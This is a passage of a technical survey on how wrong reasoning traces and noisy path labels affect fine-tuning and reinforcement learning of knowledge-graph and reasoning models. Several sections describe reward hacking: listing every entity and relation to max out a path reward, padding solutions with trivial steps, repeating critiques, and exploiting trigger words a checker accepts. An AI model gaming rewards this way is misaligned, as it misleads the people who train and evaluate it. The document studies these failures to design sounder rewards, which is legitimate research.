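| Group | Share of the dataset | Correct traces out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
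| One or two hops | 80% | 48 |
| Three hops | 15% | 42 |
| Four hops | 5% | 30 |

Of the 150 traces, 120 (80%) are correct. The weighted estimate is 0.80 × 96% + 0.15 × 84% + 0.05 × 60% = 92.4%, with a margin of about 4.7 percentage points. The team should report the 60% for four-hop questions separately, because their 5% weight gives them little effect on the average.

Recall is much harder to estimate by hand. Suppose the verifier accepts 1,000 paths, of which 850 are correct, and rejects 19,000. People check 100 of the rejected paths and find two correct ones. This suggests that the verifier rejected 380 correct paths and that recall is 69%. But the confidence interval for two out of 100 runs from about 0.6% to 7%, so recall could be anywhere from 39% to 89%. These estimates also leave out any correct paths that the search didn't find.

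A program can grade more traces than people can, but people need to check its accuracy first. Nguyen and colleagues had two experts review 100 written answers that a program had compared with Freebase. When the program marked reasoning as faithful to Freebase, it was right 95% of the time, but it identified only 84% of the faithful reasoning. If such a program marked half of a collection as faithful, the true share of faithful traces would be about 0.50 × 0.95 / 0.84, or 57%. This correction holds only if the new collection resembles the one the experts checked.

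Datasets with known traces, such as GTSQA, allow large tests with little labour, but they may be too easy for a verifier. Questions written from a path tend to follow the wording of its relation names, so a verifier can succeed by matching words. Testing on *HiddenPathQA* as well would show how much a verifier relies on word matching.

But a path known by construction may not justify its answer. One *HiddenPathQA* question asks which disease betaxolol hydrochloride can treat. The reference path goes from the drug to a protein it acts on, to the gene for that protein, to high blood pressure, which is associated with the gene. The answer is right, but a genetic association doesn't establish that the drug works. When the builders excluded one-step shortcuts, they also removed the questions where Wikidata could have confirmed the answer by linking the drug directly to a condition it treats. A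 verifier that rejected the betaxolol path would lose a point on this test, although rejecting it would be defensible.

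## What wrong traces do to a model that imitates them

Supervised fine-tuning treats every accepted trace as correct. If w_q(z) is the weight of path z among the labels for question q, and π(z | q) is the probability that the model gives it, training makes this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ_q Σ_z w_q(z) · log π(z | q)

The loss grows without limit as the probability of an accepted path approaches zero, so the model has to assign some probability to every accepted path, including the spurious ones. How much it assigns depends on the other questions. For questions that differ only in the names they mention, the loss is smallest when each path's probability equals its average weight across those questions.

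### Ten questions about where someone died

In a hypothetical training set, ten questions have the form "In which country did this person die?" Nine of the people died in their country of citizenship, and the tenth died in exile. For each person, the graph has a two-hop place-of-death path and a one-hop citizenship path. The table shows what a model would learn from five sets of labels if it learned the averages exactly.

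| Labels for the ten questions | Place of death | Citizenship | Other paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three errors, each a different path | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Three errors, all citizenship | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Both paths wherever both reach the answer, equally weighted | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Shortest path only | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Scattered errors still take 30% of the probability, but they split it among several wrong paths. The correct path would remain the most probable even if six of the ten labels were wrong, as long as no single wrong path had four or more of them. When all the errors are the same, the wrong path becomes the most probable as soon as its labels outnumber the correct ones. With shortest-path labels this happens immediately, and citizenship becomes the rule for this kind of question.

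Answer accuracy barely reveals the difference. Suppose we ask about 100 new people, 90 of whom died in their country of citizenship, and each model always follows its most probable path. A model trained on any of the first four sets of labels answers all 100 questions correctly. A model trained on shortest-path labels still answers 90 correctly, but none for the right reason. It would answer every question wrong if the test included only people who died outside their country of citizenship.

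Real systems reduce the effect by using several paths at once. Luo and colleagues' system, RoG, takes the five most probable relation paths and passes everything they retrieve to an answering model. In the shortest-path case above, the place-of-death path has a probability of 10% and would probably still be among the five. The answering model would have to choose between two countries for each exile. The harm is greater when the correct path is not among the five, because the answering model does not receive the evidence.

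### The same retrievers with two sets of labels

GTSQA includes reference triples, so Cattaneo and colleagues could train the same systems on correct and incorrect labels. They used RoG, SubgraphRAG and SR, a 2022 system in which a small text encoder builds a path one relation at a time. They trained each system three times on the reference triples and three times on all shortest paths to the answer. GPT-5-mini then answered the test questions from whatever each system retrieved. An answer counted as correct if it contained the exact name of at least one recorded answer.

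| System | Labels | Correct answers | Reference triples found | Retrieved triples that belong to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | Shortest paths | 45.3% | 23.7% | 3.8% |
| SR | Reference triples | 51.8% | 30.2% | 3.4% |
| RoG | Shortest paths | 64.2% | 46.4% | 10.0% |
| RoG | Reference triples | 67.5% | 54.7% | 24.0% |
| SubgraphRAG | Shortest paths | 75.1% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| SubgraphRAG | Reference triples | 78.2% | 79.1% | 1.3% |

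The gains in correct answers are 6.4, 3.3 and 3.1 percentage points. Cattaneo and colleagues describe them as increases of 14%, 5% and 4%, which are relative to the lower score. All three are too large to be sampling error.

The effect of shortest-path labels is clearest in RoG. Trained on these labels, it retrieved 70.7% of the answer entities, compared with 71.8% when trained on the reference triples, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But it found far fewer of the triples that justify the answers, and most of what it retrieved was irrelevant. It had learned to reach answers by the wrong routes, as the model in the ten-question example did.

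The choice of labels made almost no difference on one-hop questions, but the difference grew with every added hop. On four-hop questions, RoG's share of relevant triples was more than nine times as high with the reference labels, and SR found the answer entity more than twice as often. The training set has only 23 questions with four or more hops, so the systems must have learned most of what helped or hurt them on four-hop questions from shorter ones. This suggests that faulty patterns learned from two-hop and three-hop labels carry over to longer chains.

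The benefit for harder datasets is probably larger than the overall gains. About 58% of GTSQA's training questions need only one hop, and for these the shortest paths are nearly identical to the reference triples. A dataset of mostly three-hop questions would contain many more wrong labels.

Cattaneo and colleagues also report that better labels help more when the answering model is stronger, but that pattern comes from SubgraphRAG and doesn't hold across all their results. When the older GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, the gains were 6.7 points for SR, 4.5 for RoG and 3.1 for SubgraphRAG. A stronger answering model therefore made no difference in one case and reduced the gain in the other two.

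### Labels chosen by a language model

When the dataset has no reference triples, developers can only compare one imperfect set of labels with another. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues on CWQ, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, GPT-4o's labels raised F1 by about two points over shortest paths and raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 63.8% to 68.0%. GPT-4o-mini's labels did not raise F1.

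The benefit was less consistent on WebQSP, where most questions need one hop. With a small Llama model writing the answers, GPT-4o's labels raised F1 from 74.3 to 74.8 but lowered the share of questions with a correct answer from 88.7% to 87.8%. Both changes are too small to mean much. If shortest paths are usually right, better labels have few errors to correct.

Yao and colleagues suggest that shortest-path labels may have an advantage. On CWQ with GPT-4o as the answering model, their system scored slightly below SubgraphRAG, which is trained on shortest paths (58.8 against 59.1). They reason that noisy labels lead a retriever to collect a wider range of facts, and that a strong answering model can ignore the irrelevant ones. To test this, they combined both kinds of label and allowed up to 100 triples per question, which raised F1 to 59.6. But because they changed both the labels and the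 number of triples, the result doesn't show which change helped. In GTSQA, however, where the same SubgraphRAG system was trained on each set of labels in turn, the reference triples led to wider coverage of the evidence.

### Labels chosen by a path scorer

Gao and colleagues used their path scorer to relabel the training data of two existing systems without changing the systems themselves.

| System | Labels | WebQSP F1 | CWQ F1 |
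|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Shortest paths | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| RoG | Highest-scoring path that reaches an answer | 72.4 | 57.7 |
| SubgraphRAG | Shortest paths | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| SubgraphRAG | Paths weighted by score | 78.2 | 60.5 |

RoG's gains of 5.4 and 4.1 points are the largest here, but replacing wrong paths with right ones explains only part of them. RoG originally learned from all of a question's shortest paths, weighted equally, while the new labels give it one path per question. Training on one path concentrates the model's probability on it, even if that path is no more accurate than the ones it replaces. The new label can also be longer than the shortest path, which matters for questions with a shortcut.

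In another comparison, Gao and colleagues kept the number of paths the same. They trained their own path generator to imitate all the paths that reach an answer, either with equal weights or with weights from the scorer. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded reaching an answer. Using the scorer's weights raised F1 from 77.8 to 80.6 on WebQSP and from 59.5 to 61.0 on CWQ. The improvement is smaller than RoG's, but it is better evidence that the quality of the labels matters.

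More accurate labels don't improve answers in proportion. On WebQSP, Gao and colleagues' ranking model picked the reference path about 17 points more often than their conventional classifier, and their final scorer picked it another 17 points more often. Systems trained with the three, in that order, had F1 scores of 75.9, 76.1 and 81.9, so the first improvement in the labels came with a gain of 0.2 points and the second with a gain of 5.8. The same scorers also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can't explain the pattern, but the results are still a reason not to predict a model's performance from the error rate of its labels.

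Varying the error rate directly would be more informative. A team could start from GTSQA's reference triples, make versions with 10%, 20% or 30% of the traces replaced by spurious paths, and train the same retriever on each. Running the experiment with scattered errors and again with shared ones would test the prediction from the ten-question example.

### A weaker teacher

In one experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the teacher model that generated their demonstrations, with Qwen3-32B, a weaker open-weight model. The table shows the trained models' scores before and after reinforcement learning. Hit@1 is the share of questions for which the output includes a correct answer.

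| Stage | Teacher | CWQ Hit@1 | CWQ F1 | WebQSP Hit@1 | WebQSP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 62.1 | 86.3 | 74.5 |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-32B | 61.5 | 55.8 | 82.6 | 71.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6 | 73.9 | 92.8 | 81.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 75.6 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 80.2 |

Yan and colleagues call the final results comparable and conclude that their method is fairly insensitive to the teacher. The F1 scores give this some support, since the gap shrank from 6.3 to 3.2 points on CWQ and from 3.2 to 1.1 on WebQSP. The Hit@1 scores do not. On CWQ the gap was still 7.0 points, when repeated runs of the original model varied by only about 0.4. On WebQSP it grew from 3.7 to 4.9 points. (Their main results list a higher CWQ Hit@1 of 86.6 for the original model, which would make the gap 11 points, but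 their ablation and repeated runs both give 82.6.)

Changing the teacher also changes the style of the demonstrations and probably their length, so errors may not explain the whole gap. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that later training makes up for poor demonstrations.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Better labels helped in all these comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Other research has found that models can learn to answer well from traces that are plainly wrong.

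Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search procedure that repeatedly expands the most promising cell. A program can check whether a trace follows the rules of A* for its maze. For comparison, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze kept its correct route but was paired with the trace from a different maze.

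Models trained on the swapped traces found routes about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and did better on mazes from generators that weren't used to make the training data. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a valid route.

Similar results exist for question answering. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports on small language models that learned from questions split into checkable sub-questions. On bAbI, a set of simple stories with questions, the models gave the right answer with a wrong trace in 71.5% of cases and got both right in only 22.6%. Models trained on incorrect traces still answered well. The paper concludes that correct traces don't necessarily improve answers, which is a weaker claim than that they don't help.

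*Position* (2025), which objects to calling intermediate tokens "thinking", cites further support from mathematics and programming. It describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a small model improved greatly over its starting point after training on traces with largely incorrect calculations. Improvement over the starting point is limited evidence, though, because bad traces can be better than no training and still much worse than good ones, as with the traces written with the answer in view.

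### What happens on harder problems

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on arithmetic word problems and then made the problems harder. The team, which included Palod and Kambhampati from the maze study, used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school problems together with the exact quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23.

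Besides swapping whole traces, they tried a milder corruption, shuffling the tokens within some sentences of each trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so answers run from 0 to 22, and a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
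| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The first column understates how much trace content matters because it consists mostly of short problems. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only about 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Beyond the training range, it did little better than always answering 0. Making the swapped traces the same length as the correct ones didn't help.

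Light shuffling showed no sign of such harm. Its small lead over correct traces on the hardest problems may be chance, since the results for correct traces come from one training run. With 30% shuffled, accuracy on 15-operation problems fell by 24 points, but average accuracy over the training range fell only slightly.

The contrast between swapping and shuffling is easier to understand if traces work as a kind of memory. *State over Tokens* (2025) develops this view. A language model computes each token separately, and the tokens already written carry the state of the process from one computation to the next. They can serve this purpose as long as later computations can use them, even if the text makes little sense to a reader. A shuffled sentence still contains the name and value of a quantity in the problem, which a sentence from another problem lacks.

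*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports the same reading with a different experiment. Removing all tokens except numbers and symbols made little difference to performance, so the intermediate results seem to matter more than the sentences around them. Replacing each intermediate number with a single special token slightly improved performance on five-digit multiplication but lowered it on problems with larger intermediate numbers.

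One likely reason swapped traces worked in mazes but failed in arithmetic is the form of the answer. A maze route is a sequence of moves, so the model can work out the route while writing it, and each move records its progress. An iGSM answer is a single number. If the trace contains no useful results, the model has to do all the calculation internally, and its fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can do. The two studies also tested different kinds of transfer, and good performance on one doesn't imply good performance on the other. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, while the harder arithmetic problems needed longer chains of calculation.

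### The argument that correctness doesn't matter

These results invite an argument that developers can stop worrying about wrong traces:

1. Models trained on wrong traces answer about as accurately as models trained on correct ones.
2. The content of a trace therefore contributes nothing, and traces help only by giving the model room to compute.
3. Accurate answers are the only reason to train on traces.
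4. So there is no point in paying for correct traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues come closest to this position. They hold that if the goal is performance, we need not assume that good traces have a meaning people can follow. Puduppully and colleagues explicitly reject the broader claim that reasoning traces don't matter.

The claim about accuracy holds for the mazes and for short arithmetic problems, but not for long ones or in the knowledge-graph experiments. Those experiments also test transfer. All but 300 of GTSQA's 1,622 test questions have a structure or relation that was absent from training, so the advantage of the reference triples is mostly an advantage on unfamiliar questions. Yao and colleagues found something similar across datasets. Their retriever, which learned from GPT-4o's labels, had an F1 of 58.1 on CWQ when trained on CWQ and 56.3 when trained on WebQSP. For the same change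 in training data, SubgraphRAG, which learned from shortest paths, fell from 54.1 to 44.7. The two systems differ in more than their labels, so the labels explain only part of that difference.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that the content of the traces is useless either. A trace can be invalid as an argument and still contain the numbers the model needs. The shuffled traces show that badly damaged wording can do little harm, and the swapped ones show the harm done when the information is lost too. A wrong intermediate result is therefore a potentially serious fault in a constructed trace, while an ungrammatical sentence is a minor one.

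Many knowledge-graph systems execute the paths they generate. When RoG produces "country of citizenship" for a question about a death, a program follows that relation and retrieves the country of citizenship. The path generator's internal calculations can't correct what the program retrieves. The answering model may know the correct country, but then the answer comes from its memory, not the graph. Results from models that only write their reasoning are therefore weak evidence about these systems. They are more relevant to Yan and colleagues' model, which reads the graph in its prompt and writes both the reasoning and the answer.

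### Using the trace to check the answer

Traces are useful for checking answers as well as for improving accuracy. A doctor who asks which drug treats a condition, or a journalist who asks where a politician died, may need to check the answer before using it. A model that answers "Portugal" because of Costa's citizenship is worse for this purpose than one that cites his place of death, even though both answers are right.

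In Puduppully and colleagues' experiments, models trained on swapped or shuffled traces produced no valid traces at any level of difficulty. Counting lightly shuffled traces as invalid is probably too harsh, because a patient reader could unscramble some of the sentences. Swapped traces can't be repaired this way because they contain quantities from a different problem.

Training on correct traces helps a model produce valid traces but doesn't guarantee them. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* found that models trained on correct traces produced more accurate traces, even where answer accuracy was similar. In the arithmetic experiments, the model trained only on correct traces almost always got the answer and the trace both right or both wrong on problems within the training range. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its right answers came with an invalid trace.

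More than half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which is the arithmetic version of a spurious path. In one iGSM problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (sections of the intestine). To find the organs per manatee, a valid trace adds the glands to the ilea. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea gets the same total, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands. A checker that only redoes the sums would accept it. Puduppully and colleagues' program rejects it because it checks that each step uses the right quantities.

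Even a valid trace can contain habits that the model copied from its training data. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on valid traces with unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps too. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the models' traces still included some calculations from the original question. A trace with no unnecessary steps is therefore weak evidence that a model worked out which steps the question needed, because the model may only be imitating concise examples.

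A valid trace also doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Puduppully and colleagues tested whether the written steps justify the answer, not whether the model relied on them. The justification is enough for a reader who wants to verify where Costa died, since they can look up both triples. But predicting how the model will behave on the next question requires knowing what it relied on, and correct training traces alone can't show that.

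## What wrong traces do to a reward signal

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the labelled trace, even if the model would never have written it, whereas reinforcement learning uses the label only to compare outputs the model wrote. In reinforcement learning, a wrong label therefore does harm only if it changes how those outputs rank, which depends on the scoring rule and on what the model tends to write.

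With T for the set of triples (s, r, o) in a question's constructed trace, Yan and colleagues' path reward is

R_path = (1/|T|) · Σ 1[s, r and o all appear in the reasoning]

and the total reward is

R = R_outcome + α · R_path

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and α is the fixed weight. Training starts with the outcome reward alone and adds the path reward later, with six sampled outputs per question.

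Of the mixes Yan and colleagues tried on CWQ, 80% outcome reward and 20% path reward gave the best validation scores. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so this mix is equivalent to α = 0.25, the value in the examples below.

The text has to contain the graph's own name for each relation. "Costa died in Figueira da Foz" contains both entities but not "place of death", so it gets no reward for that triple. In the published transcripts, the model mostly avoids this problem by copying triples from the graph in its prompt.

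### Three imperfect labels

Suppose search-and-verify wrongly kept the music path as the label for the question about Tupac Shakur's film. T then has two triples, (Tupac, featured on recording, Out The Moon) and (Out The Moon, release, Gridlock'd). Reasoning that follows his film roles never mentions "Out The Moon", so it matches neither triple and gets a reward of 1, for its right answer. Reasoning that follows the music path gets 1.25. The table gives the advantages in three possible groups of six outputs.

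| Group | Wrong answer (reward 0) | Film path (reward 1) | Music path (reward 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four film paths, two music paths | – | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Three wrong answers, two film paths, one music path | −0.99 | +0.84 | +1.29 |
| Six film paths | – | 0 | – |

When all the answers are right and some outputs take the music path, training makes the correct reasoning less likely. When half the answers are wrong, training still makes the correct reasoning more likely, but it favors the music path more. If the model never takes the music path, the wrong label has no effect.

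A smaller α wouldn't help when every answer is right. The differences between rewards are then multiples of α, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so α = 0.01 gives the same −0.71 and +1.41. A small α protects the correct reasoning only in groups that also contain wrong answers, and those become rarer as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, mentions Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. With that variant, a smaller α would reduce the harm.

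A wrong label can also lead the path reward to score correct reasoning and a shortcut equally. Suppose the label for the question about Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild is the one-step shortcut (Gregory, canonization status, saint). The correct three-step reasoning contains all three strings of the label, although in different places, so it scores full marks, as does the shortcut.

This label doesn't favour the shortcut, but it doesn't reward correct reasoning over it either. Every triple in the correct label names Gregory's child or grandchild, whom the shortcut never mentions, so that label would have given the correct reasoning 1 and the shortcut 0. Because the scoring ignores where words occur, it also gives a model that mentions the shortcut to reject it the same credit as one that relies on it.

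A correct label can also penalize sound reasoning that takes a shorter path. For the question about the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge, the reference path has two triples, and both include the municipality of Emmen. Reasoning that uses the village's direct link to the Netherlands never mentions Emmen, so it scores 0, as a spurious path would. If the direct link were the label instead, reasoning that went through Emmen would still get full marks, because it would contain the village, the relation "country" and the Netherlands.

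This fits poorly with Yan and colleagues' reason for using reinforcement learning, which is to help a model find unusual paths. In their example, three paths lead from Google to London: through an employee who lives there, through an employee's colleague, and through an employee of its subsidiary YouTube. If the verifier keeps only the first path, the reward discourages the other two. If it keeps all three and the program pools their eight triples, a model that follows the first path scores 2/8, while a model that lists all three scores 1.

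### Rewards for naming more triples

The path reward measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize irrelevant triples. If the prompt's graph has 100 triples and the label has two, naming 50 triples at random scores 0.5 on average, and naming all 100 scores 1. An even easier way to score 1 is to list every entity and then every relation. This states no facts, but it works because the parts of a triple needn't appear together.

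Models do learn to exploit rewards of this kind. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique answers and rewarded for recall of the points in human critiques. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. Switching the reward to F1 helped until the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its process reward then rose while its outcome reward fell. Repetition wouldn't raise the reward under Yan and colleagues' rule, which counts each labelled triple once.

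Their model doesn't seem to have learned to list triples. On CWQ, adding the path reward cut the average output length from 2,067 to 1,528. The model named 2.89 triples for each one in the label and covered 72.3% of the labelled triples, compared with 3.03 and 68.9% after training on the outcome reward alone. The gain in coverage is weak evidence of better reasoning because the measure uses constructed traces, which the reward trained the model to match. The shorter outputs are better evidence against listing.

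A penalty on responses longer than 3,000 tokens probably helped. Training may also have been too short for the habit to develop, since the CWQ run lasted at most 120 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only their predictions for individual examples. The models learned to list the predictions instead of finding the rule, and the reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250. The tasks are too different to assume the same threshold for CWQ, but the absence of exploitation in a short run is weak evidence that a longer run would avoid it.

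An obvious remedy is to score the path with F1. Naming 50 of 100 triples at random would then earn about 0.04 instead of 0.5. But F1 over complete triples penalizes correct reasoning more when the label is wrong. If Gregory's shortcut were the label, the correct reasoning would contain no complete triple from it and would score 0 instead of 1. Another option is a cap, which *KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026) uses for a reward that encourages a model to query the graph. One query earns 0.5, and two or more earn 0.8, so queries after the second add no reward.

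### When errors in a reward cancel out

Some reward errors only slow learning, and a short derivation shows which ones. Let r be 1 if an output deserves the reward and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the checker wrongly rewards an undeserving output with probability ρ0 and wrongly rejects a deserving one with probability ρ1. The average reward is then ρ0 for undeserving outputs and 1 − ρ1 for deserving ones, or in one formula

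E[observed reward | r] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · r

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant ρ0 and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. If ρ0 is 10% and ρ1 is 30%, J is 0.6, so correct outputs earn on average 0.6 more than wrong ones, instead of 1 more. Correct outputs earn more on average as long as ρ0 + ρ1 is less than 1. At exactly 1, both earn the same on average, and above 1, wrong outputs earn more.

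The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the output deserves the reward. Spurious paths break this assumption, because a verifier accepts some kinds far more readily than others. In this invented example, the questions ask which country someone died in.

| Reasoning | Share of all wrong reasoning | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Place of death (correct) | – | 80% |
| Citizenship | 10% | 90% |
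| Other wrong paths | 90% | 5% |

On average, the checker rewards 13.5% of wrong reasoning and rejects 20% of correct reasoning, so J is 0.665. Even with this seemingly safe value, training favours wrong reasoning from citizenship, because it receives an average reward of 0.9, while correct reasoning from the place of death receives only 0.8.

The checker's average error rate on wrong reasoning also rises during training, because the model learns to use citizenship and that path makes up more of its wrong reasoning. Once citizenship accounts for more than 88% of the wrong reasoning, J becomes negative. An audit of the checker before training would not have revealed this problem.

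An error in a path label also affects all six outputs for a question, because they are scored against the same label. Sampling more outputs therefore doesn't average out the error.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers have tested these predictions by deliberately corrupting rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. The table gives some of the results that Gupta and Joshi collected.

| Task | Error in the reward | Score with the error | Score without it |
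|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Flipped for 40% of questions | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Programming | Random with J = 0.3, mostly wrong rejections | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Programming | Random with J = 0.3, mostly wrong acceptances | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Simple puzzles | Accepts wrong outputs that open with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 85.6 |
| Simple puzzles | Accepts wrong outputs that contain "python" | 0.6 | 85.6 |

The mathematics result is striking because flipping 40% of the rewards leaves J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B had started at 4.8%. With 50% of the rewards flipped, J is 0, and the model learned nothing. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no improvement when a coin flip replaced the reward.

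The formula doesn't explain every result. A Llama model collapsed when the experimenters flipped the rewards of 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. In a programming experiment, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups did little damage, but flipping the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that flipping a whole group has no effect when all its outputs should get the same reward, while flipping one output's reward creates a false difference between them. A wrong path label affects a whole question, but it can also create false differences, as it did between the film and music paths.

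In the puzzle experiments, the damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger word brought and how often the model used the word before training. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. This suggests that spurious paths are most dangerous when the verifier reliably accepts them and the model already takes them often. Shortcuts are likely to meet both conditions if the model has first learned to imitate shortest paths.

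### Scorers for individual steps

A process reward model can replace string matching, but it also learns from labels. *DPRM* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) trains one for knowledge graphs to prefer the true path in each pair. A path counts as true if it leads from the question's entity to the answer. The false paths contain a wrong entity, a wrong relation or a break between two triples. Tupac's music path would therefore be a positive example if it reached the answer. Training on these pairs teaches the model to detect false paths but not to reject spurious ones.

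Combining the step scores into one reward causes another problem, which *SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls risk compensation. Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of a path 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, which beats a path with four steps at 0.65, so three good steps have made up for one that is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying the scores fixes this, because the first path then gets 0.07 and the second gets 0.18. But multiplication favours short paths. A one-step shortcut scored at 0.7 would beat a correct three-step path with 0.85 for each step, because 0.85³ is about 0.61.

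Chen and colleagues multiply the scores and add an estimate of how much of the question the path has yet to cover. Without that estimate, the share of CWQ questions answered correctly fell from 73.3% to 62.5%. The estimate relies on a schema, a sequence of entity types that the reasoning should pass through, such as disease, gene and microRNA. When they corrupted between 10% and 50% of the schemas used in training, performance declined gradually. But they used the scorer only to guide a search, so no model could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

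When a model trains against a step scorer, it often learns to exploit a weakness in the scorer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% during training with a process reward model. In another, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the model's solutions, so much of what the model had learned was a style that scored well.

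Rahman and colleagues saw models append solved problems to their answers, split solutions into many steps, or collapse them into a single step. Their reward formulas show why the number of steps matters. One formula is

0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · (final verdict)

A five-step solution with one wrong step receives 0.32 from the first term. Adding 15 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.38 without fixing the mistake.

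Another formula does the opposite and favours shorter solutions. Each correct step in a solution of K steps earns 1/K. The formula subtracts the group's average step reward from each step's reward, then adds up the results from the current step to the end. If the average is 0.2, the first step of a correct five-step solution gets 5 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0, while a correct one-step solution gets 0.8, before scaling. Longer solutions lose more because the average is subtracted once per step.

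The safest of their designs makes little direct use of step scores. The scorer judges every step in writing, but only its verdict on the whole solution counts. A program also rejects any solution with more than one final answer or with text after the answer. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 47.4% across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on recorded answers.

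That scorer was trained on labels decided by majority vote among 16 checks of each step, made without access to the recorded answer. The voted labels agreed with human judgements on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A scorer trained on them was also slightly better at finding errors than one trained on labels from checks that could see the answer (67.5 against 66.4). Rahman and colleagues explain that a verifier that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that reach it. The verifier in search-and-verify judges only paths that reach the answer, so it could have the same bias.

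### What the ablations compare

Rewards based on constructed traces can still be useful when some traces are wrong. The table gives the F1 scores that Yan and colleagues got with different rewards.

| Training | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 74.5 |
| Outcome reward | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Outcome reward and path reward | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Outcome reward and graph edit distance | 69.7 | 80.6 |

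Removing the path reward therefore lowers the score by 3.1 points on CWQ and 4.0 on WebQSP. As with Hit@1, the full system's CWQ score is higher in the paper's main table (77.9) than in its ablation and repeated runs. The main table's CWQ scores are exactly four points above the three-run averages for both models and both measures, so the smaller CWQ difference of 3.1 points is safer to use.

Graph edit distance counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one graph into another. The table shows the best CWQ result with this reward, which came from the smallest weight tested. That result was worse than using no path reward, and larger weights lowered the score further. Yan and colleagues suggest that the measure is too lenient, because a model can increase its reward by adding or replacing parts without matching the path exactly.

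Wrong labels are another possible explanation, but nobody has tested it. Edit distance penalizes everything in the reasoning that is missing from the label. If the label is Gregory's shortcut, the shortcut is zero edits away and the correct path is at least five. Edit distance therefore ranks the correct path below the shortcut, while string matching gives both full marks. CWQ's longer questions probably have more such labels than WebQSP's.

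Gao and colleagues compared rewards for a model that generates relation paths. They started every version from the same model, which had learned to imitate paths weighted by a path scorer they had trained. The table includes how often each of two rewards ranks the reference path first.

| Reward | WebQSP: reference first | WebQSP: F1 | CWQ: reference first | CWQ: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 80.8 | – | 61.5 |
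| 1 if the path reaches an answer | – | 80.6 | – | 61.0 |
| Overlap with the answer set (F1) | 71.3% | 80.9 | 22.2% | 60.4 |
| Learned score, if the path reaches an answer | 90.2% | 81.9 | 71.8% | 62.8 |

Only the learned score did better than imitation on both datasets. The overlap reward did worst on CWQ, where it seldom ranks the reference path first. This suggests that a more accurate reward helps, but the differences are small, and F1 on WebQSP varied by about 0.6 points between runs of the full system. Padding can't raise any of these rewards, because a program follows the generated path through the graph and scores only where it leads.

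Wang and Yu's reward includes a language model's score for the finished reasoning. Removing that score lowered performance by 3.1 points on CWQ and 2.7 on WebQSP, but only 0.2 on GrailQA. Removing the reward for a correct answer lowered performance on CWQ by 9.1 points. When GPT-4o judged the answers without seeing the recorded ones, the drop was still 7.6 points, so its judgments made up for only a small part of what the answer key had contributed.

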